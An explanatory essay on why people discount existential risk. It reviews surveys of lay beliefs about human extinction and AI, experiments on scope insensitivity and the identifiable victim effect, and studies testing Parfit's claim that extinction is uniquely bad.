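# Why people react badly to talk of humanity's long-term future: psychological and social barriers to taking existential risk seriously

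## What arguments about existential risk claim and how people first respond

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, such as a collapse of civilisation that some people survive but humanity never recovers from. Researchers in the field worry most about nuclear war, runaway climate change, engineered pandemics and uncontrolled artificial intelligence. Longtermism is the broader view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Many longtermists care about existential risk, but people can want humanity to survive without being longtermists, since extinction would also kill everyone alive today.

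The secular idea that the human species could end is fairly new. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the Enlightenment, when geoscience, demography and the study of probability made it possible to consider. Many older religious traditions had described upheavals that humanity would survive. Research on what ordinary people think of the idea is newer still, and Oregon Research Institute's *The End of the World*, a survey project that began in 2025, calls the existing scientific literature "scanty".

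### The argument in steps

Arguments for preventing extinction come in many versions, but most of them pass through the same five claims:

1. A large enough catastrophe would kill a very great number of people, and at the limit everyone.
2. If nobody survived, all the generations that might have followed would be lost too.
3. The chance of such a catastrophe is not negligible.
4. People can do something to lower it.
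5. Prevention therefore deserves high priority.

The conclusion depends on a rule for weighing probabilities against stakes, usually expected value. An action's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives is worth 100 lives in expectation, so by this rule it is better than saving one life for certain. About eight billion people are alive, so a measure that cut the chance of extinction this century by one in ten thousand would save 800,000 lives in expectation, without counting anyone born later. Counting later generations could make the figure many thousands of times larger, and some philosophers therefore conclude that preventing extinction is the most important task there is. Many people accept that prevention is a high priority but reject this much stronger conclusion.

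People can resist the argument at any step. The number of deaths is hard to dispute, but a person may feel no more at eight billion deaths than at one million. People disagree on principle about the claim about later generations. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) describes one view on which extinction is bad mainly for the people it kills. Others think the chance of extinction is tiny, or that nothing anyone does will change it. Someone who accepts all of these claims can still refuse to judge by expected value, perhaps because they dislike betting on small probabilities or think people who suffer now have first claim on help. But Coleman and colleagues mention an alternative to expected value that would favour prevention even more strongly, a "lexical" precautionary principle that puts avoiding a catastrophe before any amount of ordinary benefit.

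Real objectors differ in which of these points they dispute. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts the reasons Americans gave for rejecting it. Among them, 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, though a few of these thought it dangerous in other ways. Many said that AI was not a threat yet and that other threats were more imminent. A smaller group (8.8%) expected AI to stay under human control, and 5% thought it incapable of harm because it was not sentient, sophisticated or autonomous enough.

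Bad reactions also differ in kind. Indifferent people agree that the danger is real but carry on as before. Disbelievers think the claim is false. Others ridicule the speaker as a crank, often without judging the claim at all. Moral objectors may believe every factual premise and still find it cold to weigh hungry people against people who may never exist. These differences matter in practice because better evidence about asteroids or viruses might persuade a disbeliever but would not change a moral objector's mind.

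When people don't mention a risk, it is hard to tell why. Elsey and Moss (2024), in *British public perception of existential risks*, asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to cause extinction in the next 100 years. They estimate that 9% of the British public would name AI unprompted. When the polling company YouGov included AI in a list of options the year before, about 17% picked it. This difference is surprising because YouGov's respondents picked about two causes each, while Elsey and Moss's nearly always gave three. That should have lowered YouGov's figure, as it seems to have done for climate change (38% in YouGov's poll, 58% in Elsey and Moss's). Elsey and Moss speculate that AI may not occur to people until someone mentions it, or that people may think of it but not say so for fear of looking silly. In an American online study of July 2018, *Public Opinion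 about Existential Risk*, 49 of the 395 participants volunteered in the comment box that they rarely or never thought about human extinction, which gives some support to the first explanation.

### What people say when a researcher asks

Outright rejection is uncommon. Coleman and colleagues ran five online studies with a total of 2,147 participants. Three were surveys, of 185 Americans in July 2022, 143 people in China in February 2023 and 251 Americans in March 2024. Two were experiments, on 1,000 and 568 Americans in early 2023. The Americans came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and the Chinese participants came from a similar panel called Lucid. These are convenience samples, and the Chinese one is small (59 of the 202 recruits failed an attention check).

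In each of the three surveys, between 66% and 70% of participants said that extinction within the next 100 years would be bad, fewer than 10% said it would be good, and 21% to 27% said neither. The wording affected the answers. In the 2024 survey, 66% chose "bad" from three options, but 74% of the same people rated extinction above the midpoint on a seven-point scale of badness. The reasons participants endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who would die. Two of these reasons concern more than the people now alive, so the idea that extinction destroys more than its immediate victims is not foreign to the public.

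Most participants also thought that the risk could be reduced. In the 2022 survey, 92% said that humanity could take actions that would lower it at least slightly, and in one of the experiments 67% agreed at least somewhat that society could *meaningfully* reduce it this century. They expected most from governments and least from ordinary citizens. The median American guessed that the world spends 2% of its income on reducing extinction risks and thought that it should spend 11%. The 11% is probably not a considered budget, but it is hard to reconcile with contempt for the subject.

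Support for preventing extinction looks weaker when people have to rank it against other issues. Asked about extinction alone, 63% of the 2022 American sample agreed that reducing the risk should be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general". The 2024 sample ranked eight issues, and extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness and law and order, and ahead of only transportation and car crashes. Its ranks varied more than those of any other issue, and more than they would have if every rank from first to eighth had been equally common, so a fair number of people must have put it at or near the top while many others put it at the bottom.

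Coleman and colleagues then examined whether people's estimates of the odds explained this. The median American put the chance of extinction in the next 100 years at 5%, close to the 6% median for this century in an earlier survey of 80 specialists. The Chinese median was 15%, though the difference between the two countries could be due to chance. About three quarters of participants in each country said 1% or more. But the median participant said the chance of extinction would have to be 30% in the United States, and 40% in China, before preventing it became the very highest priority. That threshold was higher than the participant's own estimate for 71% of the Americans and 64% of the Chinese.

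These answers do not fit together well. In the same American sample, 63% agreed that prevention should be the very highest priority and 71% set a threshold that, by their own estimate, the world has not reached, so at least a third of the sample did both. It is easy to agree that something should come first when you don't have to rank it against anything else, so the ranking and the threshold are probably better guides to what people would give up.

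### Two attempts to change priorities by reasoning

If people set their priorities by the odds and the stakes, changing their view of either should change those priorities. Coleman and colleagues tested this twice.

In the first experiment, half of the 1,000 participants first read about a risk that would, if it came to pass, kill everyone in a city of one million. They named the lowest chance at which reducing that risk should be society's highest priority, then answered the same question about a risk to the whole world's population. The other half answered only the question about the whole world. The city question, included for contrast, lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5% and the share of people whose threshold exceeded their estimate from 75% to 63%. Everyone then weighed preventing extinction against five current issues on a scale from −3 (strongly favour the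 current issue) to +3 (strongly favour preventing extinction). The averages were 0.54 without the city question and 0.64 with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

The second experiment taught expected value directly. Participants in the trained group spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to estimate a probability, estimate a harm and multiply the two, with examples such as an unlikely volcanic eruption that justified costly precautions. Most learned the method, and 85% got at least two of three practice problems right. The researchers then told them to use it on the questions about extinction. Thresholds hardly moved (a median of 20%, against 22% for the untrained group), and the priority scores were nearly identical (−0.69 and −0.68). Only the estimated chance of extinction changed, and it was lower among trained participants, at 5% instead of 12%. As a result, more of the trained participants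 believed that extinction was not likely enough to be the top priority.

Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be relatively fixed rather than derived from beliefs about likelihood and harm. An older result is consistent with this. In the 2018 study, people who gave higher chances of extinction wanted the government to do only slightly more about it (a correlation of about 0.18, where 1 would be perfect agreement). But the experiments can be interpreted in other ways. Someone who has just typed a number for one city can see that the number for the whole world should be smaller, and may lower it for consistency without thinking any differently about extinction. People who received the training may have failed to apply the method from volcanoes to extinction, or they may already have reasoned in roughly that way. Coleman and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not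 closely examine how much people prioritize those now alive. Someone who believes on moral grounds that present suffering comes first has no reason to change the ranking after such training.

### Why the estimates disagree

On 2 and 3 June 2023, soon after the Center for AI Safety's statement began to circulate, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 American adults for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The most common answer was about 1%, and an estimated 13% of the public would say zero. But the median was 15% and the mean 26%, because a long tail of people gave very high numbers.

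Set beside the estimates for extinction from any cause, that median is impossible to take at face value.

| Source | Who answered | Question | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* | 395 Americans, 2018 | any cause, 100 years | 5% |
| Coleman and colleagues | 185 Americans, 2022 | any cause, 100 years | 5% |
| Coleman and colleagues | 143 people in China, 2023 | any cause, this century | 15% |
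| Coleman and colleagues | untrained Americans in the training experiment, 2023 | any cause, this century, with examples | 12% |
| Coleman and colleagues | 251 Americans, 2024 | any cause, 100 years | 5% |
| Rethink Priorities | 2,407 Americans, 2023 | AI only, by 2100 | 15% |

Extinction by AI cannot be likelier than extinction from all causes over the same period, yet the American median for AI alone is three times the usual American median for all causes. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual necessarily gave contradictory answers. Rethink Priorities also weighted its results to match the American population by age, education, party and other traits, while Coleman and colleagues reported unweighted results. The timing of the surveys doesn't seem to explain the gap, because the median for all causes was 5% both in 2022, before ChatGPT made AI a daily topic, and in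 2024. The gap is slightly harder to explain because the AI question covered only the years to 2100, while the question about all causes covered the next 100 years.

A more likely explanation is the mention of a particular cause. Rethink Priorities polled people on a statement about extinction from AI, so respondents had a specific scenario to judge. The 2024 survey by Coleman and colleagues asked whether humanity would go extinct, without naming a cause in the question. Their training experiment listed nuclear war, an asteroid, advanced AI and an engineered pandemic as examples, and the untrained participants gave a median of 12%. This comparison is only suggestive because it uses separate samples. A better test would randomly assign half of one sample to the general question and half to the single-cause question, and Coleman and colleagues call for such a test.

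The answer format can distort estimates even more. The 2018 study had people type a percentage, and hardly anyone typed a number between zero and one. For a 50-year horizon, 34% typed 0 and 19% typed 1. Earlier surveys by the researcher Spencer Greenberg offered eighteen options, six of them below 1%, and two samples of more than 200 people who saw identical wording produced medians of 1% and 0.00001%. In a 2013 survey of four countries, by contrast, the lowest option was 1%, labeled "No chance, almost no chance", and 24% of respondents put the chance of extinction within a century at 50% or more. Many people seem to start with a feeling such as "very unlikely" and pick the point on the scale that matches it. If so, the agreement of three American samples on 5% mainly shows that people convert that feeling into a number consistently when they type the number themselves. The finding that most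 people set their threshold above their estimate is more reliable, because each person gave both numbers in the same format.

Responses also depend on who attends. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that before an event at Harvard University, the audience's median estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment by AI was in the 40% to 60% band. A 2023 survey of AI researchers had found a median of 5% on a very similar question. People who attend an event about a danger are presumably more worried than most, though the questions also differed slightly and were asked more than two years apart.

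Survey answers are no more consistent when questions use words instead of numbers. In a 2023 survey reported in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), 48% of Americans agreed that "AI is likely to cause human extinction". In April 2023, Rethink Priorities offered graded verbal options and estimated that 66% of the public would call such an outcome "not at all likely". It is easy to agree with a ready-made statement, and that alone may explain much of the gap.

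The latest national poll on the subject, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, came out on 30 September 2026. It found that 73% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, also from 2026, found that only 41% were concerned that a technology *will* cause the end of the human race, even though "a technology" includes AI. "Could potentially threaten" is a far weaker claim than "will end". Concern also doesn't measure how likely people think a danger is, since they can worry about a remote danger because it would be so terrible. Changes over time are easier to trust. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that concern among American liberals rose from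 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while concern among conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

People can have this sort of concern and still do almost nothing about it. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters, taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Of these voters, 27% called it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, and 6% named AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of the whole sample called extinction likely but left AI out of their top two issues, as did more than nine in ten of those who called extinction likely. Lakshya Jain, the magazine's director of political data, thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see an effect on their own lives.

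## Why concern grows more slowly than the number of deaths

Voters may also neglect extinction because the size of the danger adds little to their concern. A catastrophe that kills eight billion people is 8,000 times as large as one that kills a million, but hardly anyone reacts 8,000 times as strongly. Psychologists and economists call it scope insensitivity when the value people put on solving a problem grows much more slowly than the problem itself. They have mostly studied how people respond to the suffering or death of birds, refugees and hungry children, in far smaller numbers.

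The best-known demonstration comes from Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*. Contingent valuation is a survey method that puts a money value on something without a market price by asking people what they would pay for it. In May and June 1991, the team recruited shoppers at two malls in and near Atlanta, and 1,205 of them filled in a booklet about waterfowl that die in waste-oil ponds. The booklet described a rule that would make owners cover the ponds with wire netting and raise the price of oil products and most other goods. Shoppers then stated the most their household would agree to pay each year in higher prices. The team randomly gave each shopper one of three versions, in which the nets would save about 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year.

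The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, and the median was $25 in all three groups. Individual answers varied so widely that the $8 difference between the smallest and largest rescue could easily be chance. A rough calculation from that spread gives a range from $21 less to $37 more for the largest rescue. Even at the top of that range, shoppers would pay only about 50% more to rescue a hundred times as many birds.

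Some of this can be explained without assuming that people ignore numbers. In pretests, many people guessed what the nets would cost instead of what the birds were worth to them, and covering a pond costs the same however many birds land on it. The team added a sentence to direct people back to the birds' value, but it may not have worked for everyone. The booklets also gave the deaths as a share of the 8.5 million waterfowl on that migration route: "much less than 1 percent", "less than 1 percent" and "about 2 percent". A shopper who cared about the population's survival rather than each duck had little reason to pay more in one version than in another.

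### Why the amounts might stay flat

Daniel Kahneman, Ilana Ritov and David Schkade proposed in 1999 that people answer such questions by picturing a typical case, perhaps a single bird soaked in oil, and converting the strength of their feeling about it into dollars. The image is the same for 2,000 birds as for 200,000, so the number hardly affects the answer. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* uses a similar idea, describing emotion as an on/off system that responds to images and stories but hardly to numbers.

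A rival explanation is that people respond to deaths much as they perceive brightness or loudness. In the 19th century, Ernst Weber and Gustav Fechner found that people notice a change only when it is large enough relative to what is already there. Someone who can just notice 5 grams added to 100 would need about 50 grams added to a kilogram to notice a change. Slovic (2006) argues in *If I Look at the Mass I Will Never Act* that feelings about lives work in much the same way, so each further death adds less concern than the one before.

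The curve v(N) = N^a expresses this, where N is the number of deaths, v(N) is how bad they feel, and a is an exponent between 0 and 1. If a is 0.5, the felt badness is the square root of the number of deaths, which is 1,000 for one million deaths and about 89,000 for eight billion. The number of deaths has grown 8,000 times larger, but the felt badness only about 89 times.

The exponent of 0.5 is illustrative, and the result depends heavily on it. *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1996) cites experiments in which people judged how large the death tolls of wars seemed, and their judgments gave an exponent of 0.32. The paper adds that a war with nine times as many deaths seemed about three times as large, but this fits an exponent of 0.5. With 0.32, it would seem about twice as large. When participants saw the same tolls as deaths per day, the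 exponent rose to 0.99, which is almost exactly proportional. The table applies these values to the step from one million deaths to eight billion. Its last row uses the exponent that best fits the average payments for 2,000 and 200,000 birds.

| Exponent | Where it comes from | How many times worse 8 billion deaths feel than 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | strict proportion | 8,000 |
| 0.99 | war deaths shown per day | about 7,300 |
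| 0.5 | illustration | about 89 |
| 0.32 | war deaths shown per war | about 18 |
| 0.02 | payments for birds | about 1.2 |

The exponent is not a fixed property of the mind, since it moved from 0.32 to 0.99 when the wording changed. This explanation also doesn't fully account for the bird payments. With an exponent of 0.32, shoppers would have paid more than four times as much for 200,000 birds as for 2,000, but their payments were flatter than that. The typical-image account fits the bird result better, but it doesn't explain as well why people responded to the numbers in the war experiments.

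Both accounts assume that large numbers fail to produce a matching feeling. Daryl Cameron and Keith Payne argued in 2011 that large groups do produce strong feelings, but that people deliberately dampen them because they expect helping to be costly or upsetting. *Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited* (Hagman, Tinghög and colleagues, 2022) describes the main experiment behind this claim, in which 120 people read about either one child or eight children in Darfur. The researchers told half of them that they would later have to say how much they would donate. That half felt less compassion for eight children than for one, while the other half felt more.

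Hagman and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,177 people and found more compassion for eight children than for one, with or without the warning. The warning changed expectations only slightly. About 67% of the people who received it expected a request for money, compared with about 59% of those who did not. When the researchers grouped people by what they had expected, they still found no damping, and those who expected a request felt slightly more compassion. Slovic, who favours a competing explanation, co-wrote the replication, and the team did not repeat two other experiments from the original paper. Deliberate damping may well happen sometimes, but the best-known evidence for it did not replicate.

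### Saving the same number from a larger group

If felt badness follows the curve, saving a fixed number of lives should seem less valuable when more lives are at risk. This proposed tendency is called psychophysical numbing. With an exponent of 0.5, saving 4,500 people in a refugee camp where 11,000 are at risk lowers the felt badness from about 105 to about 81, a drop of 24. Saving 4,500 in a camp where 250,000 are at risk lowers it from 500 to about 495.5, a drop of only 4.5.

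Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues tested this by asking 54 students to imagine that they were officials of a small developing country and to compare pairs of programmes that cost about the same. One programme would improve the country's roads and another would create jobs. Two others would each save 4,500 lives by bringing clean water to Rwandan refugees with cholera, one in a camp of 11,000 and the other in a camp of 250,000. The two water programmes never appeared in the same pair, so the researchers compared how well each did against roads and jobs on a scale from −6 to +6. The small-camp programme averaged 0.45 and the large-camp programme −0.20. When asked directly at the end, 44% of the students said it was better to save lives in the small camp, 42% had no preference and 14% chose the large one.

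A preference for the small camp could be sensible if a limited supply of water might start a riot in the large, crowded camp, or if the people saved there would soon catch cholera again. Only one student mentioned riots, while seven mentioned infection, and several of those seven gave it as a reason for helping the large camp.

In a second experiment, 162 students judged whether to send a water-purifying plane that would keep about 1,500 people alive each day. For small camps, they rated its benefit at 6.46 out of 8 and chose to send it 93% of the time, compared with 4.54 and 59% for large camps. The curve also implies that the last lives saved should seem more valuable than the first, because they bring the death toll close to zero. The ratings fit this prediction only slightly (5.73 for camps that already had most of the possible help, 5.27 for the others), and decisions to send the plane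 hardly changed.

Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, repeated both experiments in five rounds with a total of 4,799 people in the United States and Britain. The comparison with roads and jobs failed to replicate in three attempts, and each time people instead favoured saving 4,500 lives in the larger camp, the reverse of the original result. The experiment with the plane replicated in both attempts, once with a slightly larger effect than the original and once with a much smaller one.

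The split may come from a difference in design. Each page of the plane experiment stated what share of the camp's water needs the plane would meet, while the figure of 1,500 lives appeared in the introduction. The plane would raise coverage from 5% to 50% in a small camp that had received little help, but only from 5% to 7% in a large one. Dickert, Västfjäll and colleagues (2015), in *Scope insensitivity*, point out that saving 80% of the people in danger is clearly good, while saving 80 people is hard to judge without knowing how many were in danger. People who see a percentage on every page will probably use it. The roads and jobs programmes used for comparison also differed in that they helped the official's own country, and Ziano and colleagues list a preference for one's own country among the possible causes of their results.

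So people reliably prefer to save a larger share of lives when they are shown the share. There is much less evidence for the broader claim that they care less about each life as the death toll rises. The reversed result doesn't show that people weigh lives equally either, because someone who did would have no preference between two rescues that each save 4,500 lives.

### One child and many

Fundraisers often show a single named child instead of statistics about millions. The identifiable victim effect is the supposed tendency to give more to a specific person than to anonymous victims. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) paid 121 people at a Pennsylvania university $5 each in one-dollar bills for completing an unrelated survey, then handed them a letter asking for a donation to Save the Children. People who saw a picture and short description of a little girl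 gave an average of $2.83, while those who read facts about starvation in Africa gave an average of $1.17.

Half of the participants first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific individuals than to statistics. After this lesson, donations to the girl fell from $2.83 to $1.36, while donations prompted by statistics stayed about the same, at $1.26 compared with $1.17. The lesson made people more consistent, but only because they gave less to the girl. Small and colleagues think that deliberate reasoning can weaken sympathy but cannot create it where there was little. They consider the inconsistency a bias, but they don't claim that $2.83 was too much or $1.17 too little, since there is no correct donation.

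The identifiable victim effect now looks doubtful. *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* (Maier, Wong and Feldman, 2024) reports a failed replication. An entry in FORRT's public register of replications, *Sympathy and callousness*, gives the effect size as 0.000, with an upper limit of 0.003, which means that identifying the victim explained practically none of the variation in giving. *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate* (Lake, 2026) describes a July 2026 review by René Bekkers and colleagues in Amsterdam, which found that the effect had also failed in field experiments and in a registered report, a study that a journal accepts before anyone knows the results. There is therefore little reason to think that campaigners could make people care about existential risk by focusing on identifiable victims.

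Failed replications of this kind don't show that giving rises with the number of victims. *The elusive power of the individual victim* found no difference between appeals for one victim and appeals for many, so giving neither fell nor grew as the number rose. Donors who give the same amount in both cases may not be making a mistake. Five dollars buys the same quantity of food whether a thousand people are hungry or a million, so a donor who thinks about what the gift will achieve has no reason to give more in the larger famine. *Mental Imagery, Impact, and Affect* suggests that donors may even see a gift as less effective when more people are in need, and so feel less regret about keeping their money. With existential risk, too, someone can believe that eight billion deaths would be far worse than a million and still do no more about it, because they doubt that they can make any difference.

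### Seeing two sizes side by side

Each shopper in the bird study saw only one number, which psychologists call separate evaluation. In joint evaluation, the same person sees the different numbers together. A shopper who reads only about 20,000 birds can't easily tell whether that is a lot. A shopper who also saw 2,000 and 200,000 could compare them, and if everything else were the same, the number would be the only thing to respond to. Slovic suggests that people would probably not feel or value any difference between saving 87 lives and saving 88 if they saw the two cases separately. Most people who saw both would surely choose to save 88.

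Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues found a change of this kind in a third experiment. They asked 165 students to imagine running a charitable foundation with requests for $10 million from three medical institutions. Each institution had a treatment for a different disease, and the diseases killed 15,000, 160,000 and 290,000 people a year. For each disease, the students wrote down the smallest number of lives that the treatment would have to save to deserve the money. Most (65%) set a higher minimum for deadlier diseases, with medians of 9,000, 60,000 and 100,000. Another 28% gave the same number each time, and their median was only 100.

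The same students then saw the three treatments together, with the expected results filled in. The treatments would save 10,000 of 15,000 people, 15,000 of 160,000 and 20,000 of 290,000. Most students now favoured the treatments that saved more people, and only about 16% ranked all three by the share of victims saved. But the emphasis had also changed, from how many people the disease killed to how many the treatment would save, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from seeing the options together.

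A related fundraising technique, "unit asking," gets donors to think about helping one person before they decide how much to give to a group. According to Lake, it is among the few tactics that have survived replication. The city question in Coleman and colleagues' experiment took a similar approach, though it lowered people's thresholds without clearly changing their priorities.

Comparing the numbers directly does not always lead people to choose to save more lives. Dickert and colleagues report that some people would help a larger proportion of victims even when this means helping fewer of them, and that pointing out the trade-off does not seem to change their minds. A few may be acting on principle. The philosopher John Taurek held that saving one life and saving another don't add up to a larger good, so someone who can save either one person or fifty should flip a coin. People who hold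 that view are not biased when they ignore the numbers. But anyone who sees both sizes and agrees that the larger loss matters far more falls short of their own standard if they are equally concerned about each loss when they consider it separately.

### The reply from survey economists

Many economists who use contingent valuation think that critics have made too much of the bird study. They reply that well-designed surveys often find that people will pay more to protect more. The bird study has obvious weaknesses by this standard. Shoppers filled in the booklets themselves, in 10 to 12 minutes on average, and few had any experience of the distant problem they were asked about. Desvousges and colleagues left out 29% of the answers, mainly because people gave no number or seemed to reject the exercise. They note that a survey on visibility in the Grand Canyon, which used personal interviews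 and asked about a famous landscape, excluded only about 10%.

Exxon also had a lot of money at stake. It hired the team after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, when it expected officials to use this kind of survey to put a price on the damage. Kevin Boyle, a member of the team, writes that the company did not influence the choice of topics or how the researchers did the work, though they knew their findings might end up in court. The booklets were still assigned at random, but Exxon's funding helps explain why the result became so contentious.

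The argument has continued for decades. Whitehead (2024) defends common survey practices against Desvousges and two co-authors in a dispute over a stricter "adding-up" test. A scope test checks only whether people would pay more for a larger benefit, while an adding-up test checks whether the amounts they would pay for its parts, one after another, add up to what they would pay for the whole.

The economists' reply only partly resolves the problem for existential risk. Suppose that people in a good survey pay 30% more for ten times as many birds. This response to scope is consistent with economic theory, because households have limited budgets and the hundred-thousandth duck may add little to what people value about ducks. But if responses kept growing at that rate, eight billion deaths would seem less than three times as bad as one million. A survey can therefore pass the economists' test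 and still show a response far out of proportion to the stakes. Diminishing value is also harder to defend for human lives, since it means that each additional person counts for less than the one before.

### From thousands of deaths to billions

The refugee and disease experiments involved at most 290,000 people at risk, and the bird study at most 200,000 birds. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter on biases still applied the bird result to human extinction, and others have often done the same. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues expected people to have trouble grasping the difference between 10,000, 100,000 and a million deaths in a nuclear war, and they noted that writers use words like "disaster" both for Hiroshima and for far smaller events. Their expectation seems plausible, but they did not test it.

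Coleman and colleagues' comparison of a city with the whole world comes closest to a full-scale test. A 0.0125% chance of losing eight billion people amounts to one million expected deaths, the same number as the certain loss of the city. Someone who judges by expected deaths and would make saving the doomed city society's highest priority should therefore give preventing extinction the same priority at 0.0125%. Among participants who had first thought about the city, the median chance required was 9.5%, 760 times higher. Scope insensitivity probably explains only part of that gap, because many people don't accept expected deaths as the basis for setting priorities, and many treat any chance below 1% as zero.

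The evidence on proportions suggests that extinction might affect people more than the number of deaths alone would predict. Small and colleagues observe that a single endangered child is one victim out of one, or 100% of the group. Extinction also kills 100% of the group. If people respond mainly to proportions, extinction should strike them as very bad, while a policy that lowers the risk by one in ten thousand would look trivial.

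A group's survival might also matter in its own right. Dickert and colleagues describe a way of valuing lives in which each death counts equally until the losses threaten the group's survival, after which every further death counts for more. On that view, the last billion deaths would be worse than the first, even without counting the future generations lost with them. Experiments about sending water to refugee camps can't show whether people judge this way, because humanity's survival isn't at stake in them.

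## Why extinction is judged little worse than near-extinction

The last deaths in an extinction might matter more than the earlier ones because nobody would be left to rebuild. To illustrate this idea, the British philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers in 1984 to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Almost anyone would rank them in that order, from best to worst. Parfit expected most people to say that the gap between peace and the 99% war is larger than the gap between the 99% war and the death of everyone. He thought the second gap was far larger.

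Parfit's reason was the length of the future. The Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years and civilisation is only a few thousand years old, so the survivors of a war that killed 99% of people could have nearly all of human history ahead of them. He thought that people with quite different values could agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by total happiness, would object to the loss of so many happy lives. Others see little value in a sum of happiness but care about science, art and progress towards a just world, and they would object because the greatest achievements in these areas still lie ahead.

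Someone who counts only deaths gets the opposite answer, because a war that kills 99% of people kills 99 times as many as the further step to extinction would.

### The experiments

Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested Parfit's prediction on about 2,500 people in all in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They replaced "peace", which has pleasant associations, with "no catastrophe", and did not specify the kind of catastrophe. They also lowered the toll of the smaller catastrophe from 99% to 80% to make recovery seem more plausible. Participants ranked the three outcomes from best to worst. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and everyone's death worst then said which difference was greater "in terms of badness". The researchers classed participants as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they chose the difference between 80% and 100%.

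This is a demanding standard, because the difference between 80% and 100% is the greater one only if extinction is more than twice as bad as near-extinction. By deaths alone, it is 1.25 times as bad. Someone who thinks that losing the future is as bad as killing half of everyone now alive would put the ratio at about 1.9, so the researchers would still count that person among those who don't find extinction uniquely bad.

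For people who share Parfit's view, the standard is easy to meet. The philosopher Nick Bostrom conservatively estimates that humanity's future could contain 10^16 lives, more than a million times the number of people alive today. Even if each of those lives counted only a millionth as much as a present life, extinction would be more than twice as bad as a catastrophe that kills 80% of people and allows a full recovery.

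The researchers randomly gave each participant one version of the comparison. They used five versions with 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States, and two of those five with 196 Oxford students and 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. The table shows what share of those who gave the expected ranking found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version | Britain | United States | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
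|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain comparison | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Reminder about long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |
| Zebras instead of humans | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilisation instead of death | 47% | 29% | – | – |

Parfit was right about most people, though not because they didn't care about extinction. In a separate sample of 183 Americans, 78% called it bad, and the average rating of how strongly it needs to be prevented was 6.0 out of 7.

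### Sympathy for the victims

The zebra and sterilisation versions test whether sympathy for the dead draws attention away from the loss of the future. The researchers expected people to feel less for individual zebras than for individual humans, but still to care whether zebras survive as a species. In the sterilisation version, the catastrophe kills nobody but leaves 80% or 100% of people unable to have children. If everyone is sterile, humanity still has no future, so the long-term loss is the same as in the plain version.

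Both changes raised the share who found extinction uniquely bad, although the effect of sterilisation in the United States (29% against 19%) could be due to chance. Pooling the two countries gives 39% for sterilisation and 22% for the plain comparison, so sterilisation probably has an effect, but a smaller one among Americans.

The zebra and sterility versions both change something besides sympathy. People are used to thinking about wild animals as species, and they may find it easy to believe that zebras could recover from a loss of 80%. Universal sterility would also harm people who are already alive, because they would grow old without young people to run hospitals or grow food. A world in which 20% could still have children would avoid the worst of this. A person could therefore judge 100% sterility to be far worse than 80% without considering the distant future.

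Coleman and colleagues found that most of their participants assumed extinction would come through a catastrophe involving great suffering. Participants thought a painful extinction was worse than a painless one, but on average they judged both to be bad. So suffering seems to account for only part of what people dislike about extinction.

### Do people simply forget the future?

In the reminder, the researchers asked participants to "please remember to consider the long-term consequences", with the last three words in bold, and pointed out that humanity could recover from a catastrophe that kills many people but not from one that kills everyone. The reminder contained no information that participants could not have worked out for themselves, yet it roughly doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad. The researchers concluded that people neglect the long-term consequences unless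 someone mentions them. A summary of *The Psychology of Existential Risk* adds that the original judgment "wasn't particularly stable".

But a participant who reads the reminder, a bold request to consider the long term, can guess that the researchers might want an answer that gives it weight. When Schubert (2018), in *Psychology of Existential Risk and Long-Termism*, presented the results in London, an audience member asked whether the team had tried a version that drew attention to suffering, and they had not. A useful test would give people both reminders, one about the victims and one about the future. If half of them still found extinction uniquely bad, the researchers' explanation would be much more convincing. Participants were clearly not just obeying the reminder, since half of the British and 61% of the Americans read it and still chose the difference between no catastrophe and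 80% dead.

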